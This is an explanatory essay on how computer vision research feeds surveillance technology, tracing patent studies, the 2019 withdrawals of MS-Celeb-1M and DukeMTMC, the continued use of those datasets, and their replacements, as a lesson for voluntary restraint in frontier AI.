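# Computer vision's response to surveillance concerns, 2018–2026, and what it implies for voluntary restraint in frontier AI

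## How computer vision research became tied to surveillance

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images and video. A vision system might label a whole picture, draw a box around each car, outline a tumour or name a person. Much of the field's work is not specific to one kind of subject. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, sorted papers from 2019 by research task and found general-purpose tasks, such as detecting objects of any kind, in roughly half of them.

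From about 2018, critics inside and outside computer vision pressed the field to limit its contribution to surveillance. Some researchers withdrew datasets, conferences wrote ethics rules, and a few large companies stopped selling certain products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models now make similar promises, and the vision field's record is long enough to show what happens to such promises over several years. To understand that record, readers need to know roughly how vision research ends up in police cameras.

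### Faces, bodies and general methods

Facial recognition matches a face image to an identity. A phone does this one-to-one, comparing the face in front of it with a single stored face and unlocking if they match. A police system usually works one-to-many, comparing a face from a camera with a database of people, most of whom don't know about the search. Person re-identification instead recognises the same person across different cameras, usually by body and clothing, and doesn't need a name. A re-identification system can follow someone through a railway station as "the person in the red coat", and one face match or ticket purchase along the route then links the whole track to a name.

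Research on re-identification grew quickly, from about 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, by Acharya and colleagues' count. The most cited of the 2019 papers reported a neural network that tracked shoppers across six supermarket cameras, with tests on Market-1501, a public set of images. According to that paper, progress on Market-1501 came mostly from general improvements in how to train neural networks and less from methods specific to re-identification, so people who had never worked on tracking had helped improve it.

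The reason is how these systems learn. A neural network is a long chain of adjustable numerical operations, and training changes the numbers until the outputs match labels that people have supplied. The same procedure works with different kinds of labels, so scans with marked tumours can produce a tool for a clinic, and street scenes with marked pedestrians can produce a detector for a car's braking system. The same pedestrian detector, mounted on a lamppost, can count or follow passers-by. It can also help protect them. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of British professionals, describes "virtual fences" that alert staff when a person enters a dangerous area.

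Research reaches commercial products through the datasets, benchmarks and pre-trained models that researchers share. A dataset is a collection of images, usually with labels. A benchmark adds a fixed test and a score, which researchers use to compare methods and companies can use to check their products. A pre-trained model is a neural network that has already been trained, often on a very large dataset. A company can download one and train it a little further on its own images, which saves most of the cost of starting from scratch. Companies can use all of these without the original researchers knowing. In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace documented this kind of use on a website called MegaPixels. According to HfG Karlsruhe, the design school where Harvey was a research fellow, they showed that companies had used openly shared face datasets to evaluate and improve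 commercial surveillance products. Companies also sell products that perform these research tasks, under nearly the same names that researchers use. *Imagining machine vision* describes a promotional video in which the Chinese firm CloudWalk offers face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification to customers in finance, security, transport and education.

Research that serves both acceptable and harmful purposes is usually called dual use, but definitions vary. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) contrasts a broad definition, which includes unintended consequences, with a narrower one limited to intentional, harmful reuse. Under the narrow definition, researchers can blame whoever misuses their work. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) goes further than either and treats dual use as the movement of algorithms, datasets and expertise between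 civilian, policing and military settings. For example, a system built to map floods may later help monitor a border.

### From curiosity to customers

Matthew Turk, one of the inventors of an early face recognition method called Eigenfaces, recalls that the field began as a research problem rather than a police project. *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?* (Turk, 2020), his keynote to a conference on face and gesture recognition (FG), lists the early motives as curiosity, the study of human perception and the challenge of a task people thought computers could not do. In the 1990s several firms sold products and hoped a market would appear. In January 2001 one of them, Viisage, scanned about 70,000 people entering the Super Bowl in Tampa without telling them. The system flagged 19 as wanted for petty crimes, but the police arrested nobody, and the scanning caused a public backlash. After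 the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government began to invest heavily in biometrics. The technology still worked badly in the field. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, it failed to identify either suspect, although official databases held photographs of both.

US defence agencies funded much early AI research, before this commercial history began. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) traced later ties through the sponsors of the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. Of 469 companies and institutes, 136 had documented military involvement and another 70 had documented surveillance involvement, together 44%. Sponsors with surveillance business were almost absent in the early years and grew more common from about 2014, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) made face recognition much more accurate. Garcia and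 Katirai acknowledge that sponsorship data cannot be used to establish that a sponsorship caused any particular use of the research.

### Following papers into patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to trace the path from research to surveillance. *Nature* published a version in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. The study covered papers from 1990 to 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, and linked more than 19,000 of them to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A manual check found that more than 99% of the links were correct and that the data included 78% of the true citations.

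Six of the researchers then read 100 papers and 100 citing patents from 2010 onward, line by line, and recorded what kind of data each technology extracts. The main target was human bodies in 74 documents and body parts, mostly faces, in 62, together 68% of the total. Another 34 dealt with human spaces such as homes, offices and streets, and six with other traces of people's lives. Twenty-two did not specify a target, and two dealt only with non-human data. The headline figure of 90% extracting data about humans applies only to the papers; the figure is 86% for the patents and 88% for all 200 documents.

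For the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of several dozen indicator words, and counted a paper as "used in surveillance patents" if such a patent cited it. Among papers cited by at least one patent, 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s met this test. The 2010s figure covers only 2010 through 2017, because patents take three to four years to appear and the team therefore left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of the trend. Both decades include eight conferences, since CVPR was not held in 1990 or 1995.

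The study's best-known claim, a "more than five-fold" rise, follows from these figures:

| | 1990s | 2010s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that at least one patent cites | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 |
| Share used in surveillance patents | 50% | 79% | 1.6 |
| Papers used in surveillance patents | about 332 | about 1,838 | 5.5 |
| Papers used only in other patents | about 332 | about 489 | 1.5 |

Most of the rise came from patents citing more vision papers (first row). If the share had stayed at 50%, the number of papers used in surveillance patents would still have grown three and a half times. The share also rose substantially, by a factor of 1.6.

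Kalluri and colleagues also found few outliers. At 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries with at least ten patented papers, most of those papers contributed to surveillance patents. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the three leading institutions. In their close reading, the researchers also found that many documents use "object" to include people. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, though the tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting".

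### How much the patent study can show

How closely computer vision research is tied to surveillance depends on what counts as surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define it very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Under this definition, a photo album that groups pictures by face counts, as does a car that brakes for pedestrians. Luca Soldaini, a co-author, defended this breadth in 404 Media's article *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, saying that a driverless car collects images of people without their consent and pointing to cases in which police had asked for the footage. That is a fair argument about what the technology makes possible, but most readers will take surveillance to mean an instrument of control, and not every pedestrian detector is one.

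Scholars of surveillance disagree on the same point. Garcia and Katirai contrast a neutral definition, in which surveillance is attention to a person, with a negative one that ties it to actual or potential harm, coercion and unequal power. They adopt the negative definition. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) takes a middle position, that surveillance is not inherently harmful but that monitoring without consent, targeting political dissent and automated consequences are warning signs. Kalluri and colleagues' counts are closest to the neutral definition, but much of their discussion, which refers to repression and domination, uses the negative one.

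The word list is another problem. It includes "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". A single occurrence is enough for a patent to count, and a plain word search would also catch "on the other hand". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but the list is still much better at detecting mentions of people and their surroundings than any intent to watch them. The annotators drew it up while reading documents from 2010 onward, so it may also fit recent patents better than older ones.

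The rule for counting papers also inflates the share. The study reports more than 11,000 surveillance patents among more than 23,000, or roughly half, yet it counts 79% of the 2010s papers as used in surveillance. The share of papers can be higher because a paper needs only one matching patent to count. If every patent had an even chance of containing an indicator word, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50% chance of counting, and a paper with five would have a 97% chance. Papers that many patents cite are therefore almost certain to count, whatever they are about. The percentages also don't describe vision research as a whole, since both the close reading and the trend cover only papers cited by at least one patent. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* nonetheless carried the publisher's press release under a headline saying that most vision research is for spying on people.

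By contrast, Acharya and colleagues counted a paper as surveillance research only if its title or abstract named one of six tasks: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, or the detection of attempts to fool a face recognition system. About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019 qualified, or 5.5%, and the share barely changed over that period. This method errs in the other direction, toward undercounting, because it excludes general-purpose work by design, and Acharya and colleagues describe it as conservative. The two results are compatible, because a small part of the field sets out to recognise or track people, while a much larger part produces methods that help with those tasks. This makes it harder to restrain surveillance by restraining research, since a rule against face recognition papers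 would leave most of the methods useful for surveillance untouched.

Defenders of the field had made their case before the study appeared. Turk's keynote lists the benefits they usually name, including finding missing people, clearing the wrongly accused, diagnosing illness and helping visually impaired people. Others object to limits on research itself. When *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in 2020, the biometrics pioneer Anil Jain warned against letting misuse "curtail scientific exchange", according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. Some respondents separated research from its applications. Chelsea Barabas of MIT replied that it was negligent to design a face recognition algorithm for medicine without considering what the police could do with it, as quoted by ID Tech Wire. The journal's editorial, *Facial-recognition research needs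 an ethical reckoning*, sided with the worried researchers but granted that the technology might have benefits.

A milder defence is that researchers should build better versions of the technology. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, recall that they read the patent study as new graduate students and took their doubts to senior colleagues, who encouraged them to develop "ethical" versions. This is the account of only three people, but the advice is familiar, and Garcia and Katirai describe a case that counts against it. In 2020 a workshop on fair face recognition ran a contest to reduce errors linked to gender and skin colour, which drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company whose systems operate in the occupied Palestinian territories, provided the prize money and labelled the images. Garcia and Katirai infer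 that a firm watching Arab populations would want software that works well on darker faces. The company had a clear incentive to use the winning methods, but they do not show that any of these entered a product.

### The events of 2018 to 2021

None of these counts can show whether the field's later measures changed anything. Although the patent study was published in 2025, its patent data end in 2020 and its trend covers papers only through 2017, before the first of the events described below. Acharya and colleagues' data end in 2019. Garcia and Katirai's data reach 2024, but they count sponsors, and sponsorship is weak evidence of what researchers released or refused to release.

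| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | The *Gender Shades* study reports unequal error rates in commercial face analysis |
| 2018 | Google pledges to limit surveillance uses of its AI |
| July 2018 | The American Civil Liberties Union tests Amazon's face recognition on members of Congress |
| 2019 | Harvey and LaPlace publish MegaPixels; Microsoft and Duke University withdraw the datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC |
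| May 2019 | San Francisco bans the use of facial recognition by city agencies |
| Early 2020 | Journalists reveal Clearview AI's database of about three billion scraped images |
| February 2020 | Joseph Redmon, creator of the object detector YOLO, says that he has stopped vision research |
| June 2020 | IBM, Microsoft and Amazon halt or pause sales of facial recognition to police |
| August 2020 | The UK Court of Appeal rules against South Wales Police over facial recognition |
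| November 2020 | *Nature* publishes its survey and editorial |
| August 2021 | Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan release a study of dataset harms based on about 1,000 papers |

### Restraint, and how to judge whether it lasted

Several of these events are cases of voluntary restraint, which means choosing not to do, release or sell something that one lawfully could. The San Francisco ban is not one, because an agency that obeys a law is not restraining itself voluntarily. Restraint by one person or company may become a norm, which is a standard of conduct that members of a field follow and expect others to follow. Kalluri and colleagues use "fieldwide norm" differently, to mean a statistical pattern in where papers end up. That pattern could exist even if nobody in the field approved of it.

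Evidence that a norm has held must include a dated occasion when somebody had the means and a good reason to break it, such as a contract on offer or a rival's launch, but still followed it. Years without a violation prove little, since a company with no buyers gives up nothing by not selling. Restraint that requires little sacrifice also proves little. *ReGraph* (2026), a paper on action recognition, warns that its method could be used for surveillance or monitoring workers, and it released only research code and models trained on 33 classes of hand movements. This suggests that some authors now feel expected to show restraint, but the limited release required little sacrifice.

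We call a norm "eroded" only if there is evidence that people once followed it and that they later dropped or weakened it, for instance by deleting a clause, resuming sales or training new models on a withdrawn dataset. A change of wording counts only if it permits conduct that the old wording ruled out.

A norm never formed if somebody proposed it and most of the people it addressed carried on as before. Opinion polls can't establish whether they did. More than 40% of the researchers in *Nature*'s survey wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, but we can't infer from this which projects they turned down. Refusals also leave few traces, because a researcher who quietly drops a project publishes no paper about it. Concluding that a norm never formed therefore requires positive evidence that the people it was meant to bind carried on, such as continued publication,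 sale or use.

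## Withdrawn datasets: MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC

In the spring of 2019, Microsoft and Duke University each took down a public dataset that surveillance companies had used in their research. In a dataset withdrawal such as these, the creators stop distributing a dataset, with or without giving a reason. Withdrawals are easier to track than most kinds of restraint, because researchers normally name their datasets in their papers and others can count who kept using a withdrawn one.

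### Scraped faces and filmed students

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 as training data for face recognition. It contained about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had collected from the web without asking them. The release also included a list of one million names. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that Microsoft supplied pictures for only a tenth of these names and left other researchers to find the rest. A joint laboratory of the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list to gather about 7 million more images of another 285,000 people.

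Microsoft used the word "celebrity" loosely. Harvey searched the dataset for journalists and found 798, with 69,219 face images. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier appeared in 107 images and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in 104. Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of corporate surveillance, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, were only on the longer list, so Microsoft had distributed their names but not their pictures.

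The computer scientist Carlo Tomasi and his group recorded the video for DukeMTMC (the last four letters stand for "multi-target, multi-camera") on Duke University's campus on one day in March 2014. Eight cameras each filmed for 85 minutes, timed to catch students walking between classes. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study. In 2016 the group and its Italian collaborators published more than 2 million frames, showing about 2,000 people, as a benchmark for tracking many people across cameras. Tomasi's team had put up posters with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody wrote in. The student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, reported in *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) that Tomasi did not mention consent forms.

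Tomasi later defended the purpose of the work in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the newspaper. He wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and that he studied the motion of objects in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". This is a fair correction, since several reports had called DukeMTMC a facial recognition dataset. But tracking people is useful for surveillance even when they aren't named. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) points out that the creators' 2017 follow-up paper listed surveillance and security as applications.

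### What Harvey, LaPlace and the Financial Times exposed

Harvey and LaPlace traced each dataset's use by finding papers that cited it, checking that the researchers had used the data, and mapping the institutions where those researchers worked. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that 143 of the papers confirmed to have used DukeMTMC, or 47.8%, came from China and 57 came from the United States, which implies a total of about 300.

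The Chinese users included Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. In April 2019, the New York Times had named these companies among the suppliers of face recognition software to police who tracked Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Researchers at two Chinese military academies had also used the data. IBM, Microsoft and a project supported by the US Department of Homeland Security had used it too, and Harvey notes that they did so for the same technical reasons as the Chinese companies.

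Corporate users of MS-Celeb-1M included IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii. Researchers affiliated with Microsoft in Asia had also used it in a paper written jointly with China's National University of Defense Technology. In April 2019, the Financial Times published an investigation based on Harvey's findings. The newspaper contacted people whose faces were in the dataset, and they had not known about it. "I am in no sense a public person," the technology writer Adam Greenfield told the newspaper.

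These lists show that company researchers trained or tested methods on the data and published the results, but not which products, if any, depended on it. Michael Schoenfeld, Duke's vice president for public affairs, said the university had no way of knowing what people had done with their copies.

### Two takedowns and two explanations

Sources give April, May and June 2019 for the takedowns. The date for DukeMTMC is clear, because Schoenfeld told the Chronicle that the website came down on 25 April. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a Princeton University blog post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, gives June, but their later paper gives April.

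The removal date for MS-Celeb-1M is less certain. The Financial Times reported the removal on 6 June 2019 (Murgia, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*) and said that Microsoft had acted within days of the newspaper's April investigation. Harvey's account gives April in one place and May in another. The site was down by 28 May, so Microsoft probably removed it between mid-April and late May.

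Microsoft said that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over", according to the version of Murgia's report in The Irish Times. It added that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes. Microsoft had organised face recognition competitions on the data, but the end of a competition is not a common reason to delete a dataset, and the timing suggests that the press coverage mattered more. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested in the same report that Microsoft's lawyers may have worried that the company had no legal basis for processing biometric data under European data protection law. Microsoft said that it was not aware of any implications under that law.

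Duke's explanation was much more specific. The university's institutional review board, which reviews research on human subjects, had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with data available only on request. The researchers had instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. In his letter, Tomasi admitted both departures, said he had failed to consult the board "at critical junctures", and apologised to the people he had recorded. The apology appeared in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website disappeared, so a researcher in another country who looked for the data would have found a dead link and no explanation.

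Neither case is a pure example of voluntary restraint. Duke was enforcing terms that its researchers had already broken, and Microsoft may have been avoiding a legal risk. Microsoft also gave up very little. It had stopped distributing the data from one website, but according to Harvey, Microsoft researchers published a paper in November 2019 in which they used MS-Celeb-1M to pre-train a system for classifying facial movements. They also released a smaller version of the dataset with their code.

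### Counting the uses in 2020

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) provide the best measurement of what happened after the withdrawals, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M because these were the most cited withdrawn datasets on a list of 54 face and person datasets. For comparison, they added Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face benchmark that was still available.

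For each dataset, they first listed its derivatives, the datasets and trained models that other people had made from it. They then used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to find papers that cited the original or one of its better-known derivatives. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled about 20% of the papers for each of the two withdrawn datasets, spread across years of publication, and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. After they removed overlaps, 946 papers remained. Peng read these and recorded which data, if any, each one had used, since many papers cite a dataset without using it.

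| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| – of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| – of derivative datasets | 17 | 72 |
| – of pre-trained models | 26 | 0 |
| Estimated uses in all collected papers from 2020 | about 270 | about 365 |

The last row extrapolates from a sample of one paper in five. The sample contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, so all the papers should contain about 54 × 5 = 270 and 73 × 5 = 365. Because the sample is small, chance alone could move either estimate by as much as a quarter. Peng and colleagues write only of "hundreds of uses in total", which is a safe reading given that uncertainty.

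They also describe their counts as lower bounds, for several reasons. They collected the papers in December 2020, before the search engine had indexed all of that year's work. When they repeated the search in August 2021, they found the original collection had missed 8% of the 2020 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 3% for DukeMTMC. Their list of derivatives was incomplete, and they searched only for those with at least 100 citations. Many papers were vague about their data, for instance mentioning "a cleaned version" of MS-Celeb-1M without saying which. The counts would also miss any company that trained a product on the faces and published nothing.

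Some of these uses may have been innocent. A paper published in 2020 could report experiments from before April 2019, or its authors might not have heard about the takedown. The count also doesn't measure how many researchers stopped, because nobody knows how many would have used the data if it had stayed online. But withdrawal did not end the use of either dataset, and reviewers accepted the papers. In their earlier blog post, Peng and colleagues had found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, some of them at leading conferences such as CVPR.

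### How the data survived

Copying was the simplest way for a withdrawn dataset to stay available. "You can't make a data set disappear," Harvey told the Financial Times. In June 2019, soon after he wrote about the disappearance of MS-Celeb-1M, someone uploaded the files to Academic Torrents, a site where users share research data directly with each other. By 10 June people had downloaded them 44 times.

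Derivatives mattered more. The most popular derivative of DukeMTMC was DukeMTMC-ReID, which used the original labels to crop individual pedestrians from the video frames. It has 16,522 training images of 702 people, and a test in which a system is given a picture of a person not in the training images and must find that person in a gallery of 17,661 images. The cropping could be fully automated, so the dataset took little work to make, but it turned a tracking benchmark into one for person re-identification. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. The people who made it were not those who had apologised, and they kept it online after Duke's site went down. Peng and colleagues found two derivatives of DukeMTMC and five of MS-Celeb-1M that were still available and included original images.

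Some derivatives appeared, or reached new users, after the takedown. In October 2019, half a year after Microsoft had said its own MS-Celeb-1M challenge was over, a workshop at a major vision conference held a face recognition contest with prize money from Huawei and the Chinese company DeepGlint. The organisers, from Imperial College London and the InsightFace project, offered entrants a 25-gigabyte download of cropped MS-Celeb-1M faces.

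Trained models were the third route, because a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M keeps working after the photographs are gone. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that had offered such models, and 20 still did. Nobody can take back copies that others have already downloaded, and open-weight models have the same problem.

Licences did little to stop this. Microsoft's licence limited MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the dataset or its derivatives. Only three of the 21 repositories repeated the non-commercial condition. Nine had licences that permit commercial use, and the other nine had no licence. Derivative datasets kept the condition more often. Four of seven did so for MS-Celeb-1M, as did all four that Peng and colleagues checked for DukeMTMC, whose licence explicitly required derivatives to keep it. When Microsoft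 closed the dataset's website, it removed the official copy of the licence, so newcomers who found the data elsewhere could no longer easily learn that sharing it was forbidden.

It is unclear whether the non-commercial condition extends to models. In online discussions that Peng and colleagues collected, one developer wrote that more or less everyone assumes such conditions do not, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

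Researchers also had a professional reason to keep using the data, because without a popular benchmark they could not compare a new method with earlier ones. One student asked on Reddit for a copy of DukeMTMC, saying that all the papers on their thesis topic used it. A researcher who abstained alone would be at a disadvantage and would have almost no effect on how widely the data circulated.

### Use since 2021

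Nobody appears to have repeated the Princeton count for later years. The nearest attempt is *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), which describes a search of GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets. The first search found only tools for cleaning data, and no machine learning system trained on the withdrawn datasets. Peng and colleagues had found uses of the datasets by following particular models, which suggests that searching by dataset name misses most uses.

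There is still direct evidence that the data remains in circulation. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable from its creators but MS1MV2, a cleaned derivative with 5.8 million images, as available. Academic Torrents lists a 162-megabyte copy of DukeMTMC-ReID on its *Duke MTMC Dataset* page, although the listing doesn't guarantee that anyone is still sharing the file.

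Two papers from 2026 treat the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M differently. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a new way to train face recognition models, reports results with data derived from MS-Celeb-1M. Its ethics statement acknowledges the withdrawal, gives fair comparison with earlier work as the reason for using the data, and encourages others to use alternatives where they can. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, use MS1MV3, a set of 5.2 million images, and say that to their knowledge none of their datasets have been withdrawn. That may be true of MS1MV3 itself, but they credit it to the 2019 contest, which used cropped faces from the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M.

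On this evidence, no norm against using withdrawn data had formed by the end of 2020. The creators' request, where they made one, was too weak to count as much of a proposal, and hundreds of uses followed. *FunFace* suggests that some researchers now feel they should at least explain their use of such data, perhaps partly because of later conference rules on withdrawn datasets. Both papers still used the data, and two papers are too few to show how common this feeling is.

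### MegaFace, Brainwash and Tiny Images

Other withdrawals followed the same exposure. Brainwash was a Stanford dataset of livestream camera images showing customers in a San Francisco café of the same name. Stanford removed it in 2019 after a request from a researcher on the associated study, and said it was committed to protecting privacy.

MegaFace was much larger, with about 4.75 million faces in 3.3 million photographs that University of Washington researchers collected from the image-sharing site Flickr. All the photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work under set conditions. Harvey (2021) calculated in *MegaFace Dataset* that 69% of them prohibited commercial use and that all of them required a credit to the photographer, which the dataset did not give. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020. Like Microsoft, it said the challenge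 had ended, and it added that maintaining the platform was too burdensome.

The clearest withdrawal was that of Tiny Images in 2020. The dataset contained 80 million very small pictures for general object recognition, so surveillance was not the main complaint. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had audited it, found offensive labels, and raised the lack of consent from the people pictured. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) lists the withdrawal among the results of that work. The creators asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) shows that Papers with Code, a website that catalogued machine learning research, added a warning to its page for the dataset.

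Peng and colleagues did not count uses of Tiny Images, so their study cannot show whether this direct request worked better than a dead link. Luccioni, Corry and their co-authors (2022), who studied several withdrawn datasets, argue that poor documentation of when and why a dataset was removed helps keep it in use. That seems plausible, but it cannot explain every case. Peng and colleagues found two Reddit posts, one about MS-Celeb-1M and one about DukeMTMC, whose writers mentioned the privacy investigations and still asked where to find the data.

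### What replaced the withdrawn data

The first major replacement for MS-Celeb-1M was a bigger dataset of the same kind. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) contains 260 million face images of 4 million people, collected from the internet. The researchers cleaned these to produce a training set, WebFace42M, with 42 million images of 2 million people. They hoped to close the data gap between universities and companies. Two years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, researchers could train on four times as many images, from twenty times as many people, as it had offered.

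Many of the people in MS-Celeb-1M were also in WebFace, whose creators took part of their list of names from the earlier dataset. Dai and colleagues later compared WebFace42M with MS1MV3 using a face matcher trained on a third dataset, with a threshold that would wrongly flag about one absent person in a thousand. They flagged 82,783 of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 (88.6%) as also appearing in WebFace42M. They didn't check those matches by eye, and when they checked matches for a different dataset, they could confirm only about 69% of those they were able to judge. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but someone whose pictures Microsoft had stopped distributing was quite likely to be in WebFace too.

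WebFace is no longer available either. Dai and colleagues obtained their copy in December 2024, but the download page had stopped working by June 2025, and its address now leads to a domain seller's holding page. No reason is known, so the creators may have withdrawn the dataset or simply neglected the site. Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 13 once-public datasets of real faces, 10 of which are no longer available from their creators.

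The second kind of replacement is datasets of synthetic faces, computer-generated pictures of people who don't exist. They include several views of each person so that a model can learn to match them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found 25 such datasets, 16 of them public.

| Dataset | People | Images | Source of the faces | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | about 100,000 | about 10 million | Web | Training |
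| WebFace260M | 4 million | 260 million | Web | Raw material for training sets |
| WebFace42M | 2 million | 42 million | Cleaned from WebFace260M | Training |
| Vec2Face | 300,000 (artificial) | 15 million | Generative model | Training |
| DigiFace-1M | 110,000 (artificial) | 1.2 million | 3D graphics | Training, some testing |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can now replace real faces. In their comparison, models trained on the best synthetic dataset reached 95.67% accuracy, against 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces. But the two best synthetic datasets are not public, and models trained on the best public one, Vec2Face, reached 93.52%. CASIA-WebFace is also a weak baseline, because it dates from 2014 and has half a million images, about one-eightieth as many as WebFace42M. The result shows that researchers can do respectable work without scraped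 photographs, but not that a company competing for accuracy would give them up.

Synthetic faces seem less suitable for testing. Dai and colleagues ran the same model on real faces and on synthetic faces from DigiFace-1M, at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. The model failed to match about 19% of same-person pairs with real faces and 66% with synthetic ones. An agency that relied on the synthetic test would badly misjudge how the system performs on real people.

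Many synthetic datasets also depend on real ones, because the programs that generate the faces are trained on photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend training generators either without real faces or only on those of people who consented, and checking that no real person is recognisable in the output.

The third option is to ask people for consent. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in 2025, uses images of people who consented, and it is meant to test vision systems for bias rather than to train face recognition. Recruiting and photographing people is slow, and datasets made this way tend to be small. Dai and colleagues examined three datasets of masked faces whose makers had photographed the participants directly. The datasets had 226, 278 and 1,018 people, which is enough for some tests, but modern face recognition models train on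 hundreds or thousands of times as many.

Obtaining consent or using synthetic faces addresses the complaint that researchers used people's faces without permission. Neither measure addresses the complaint that the research helps to build surveillance, because a model trained entirely on synthetic faces can still be used to search a crowd for a real person.

### Withdrawal and later audits

Some critics of these datasets have also worried about withdrawing them. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose work exposed offensive labels in the image dataset ImageNet, warned about "inaccessible or disappearing datasets". They argued that if a dataset has shaped systems that affect people's lives, others need to be able to study it. Without the training data, an auditor who finds that a face recognition system fails on some group will struggle to tell whether the data caused the failure.

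The WebFace case shows that this is a practical problem. Dai and colleagues found that the dataset's creators had left people from a standard test in the training data, which makes models look more accurate than they are. They could check only because they had downloaded WebFace42M before it disappeared, and they acknowledge that nobody can now get the same copy from the official source to verify their work. The people in a dataset can lose out too. After the Duke story broke, former students asked the Chronicle how to find out whether they had been filmed, but the newspaper could not obtain a list of those filmed or establish that one existed.

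Withdrawn data, including MS-Celeb-1M, has rarely disappeared, but this does little to answer the objection, because an auditor who respects the withdrawal loses access while a company with an old copy keeps it. A better answer is that creators can end public distribution and still give approved people access. Peng and colleagues suggest deciding access to risky datasets case by case. Luccioni, Corry and their co-authors propose a central archive that would record withdrawals and preserve the data, along with an appeals process and checks by publishers. Duke's review board had originally required something close to this when it approved a dataset available to researchers only on request.

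Someone has to pay for such an arrangement and decide who counts as an auditor. It also preserves the photographs, and people who never agreed to be in the dataset may reasonably object to that. Longjohn and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, machine learning still had no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that creators often withdrew datasets without giving a reason or telling anyone to stop using them.

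## Ethics rules at vision and machine learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at annual conferences, and having a paper accepted helps researchers get jobs and promotions. Organisers therefore have some power over how researchers work, including which datasets they use. After the dataset withdrawals of 2019, organisers could tell the whole field to stop using the withdrawn data, something Duke and Microsoft had barely tried to do.

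The force of an ethics rule depends on what authors must state, who can flag a paper, who decides, and what penalty follows. Typically, several reviewers assess each paper, an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision, and program chairs make the final decision. Some conferences also have ethics reviewers, who usually see a paper only after someone else has flagged it and who advise but do not decide.

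### From impact statement to checklist

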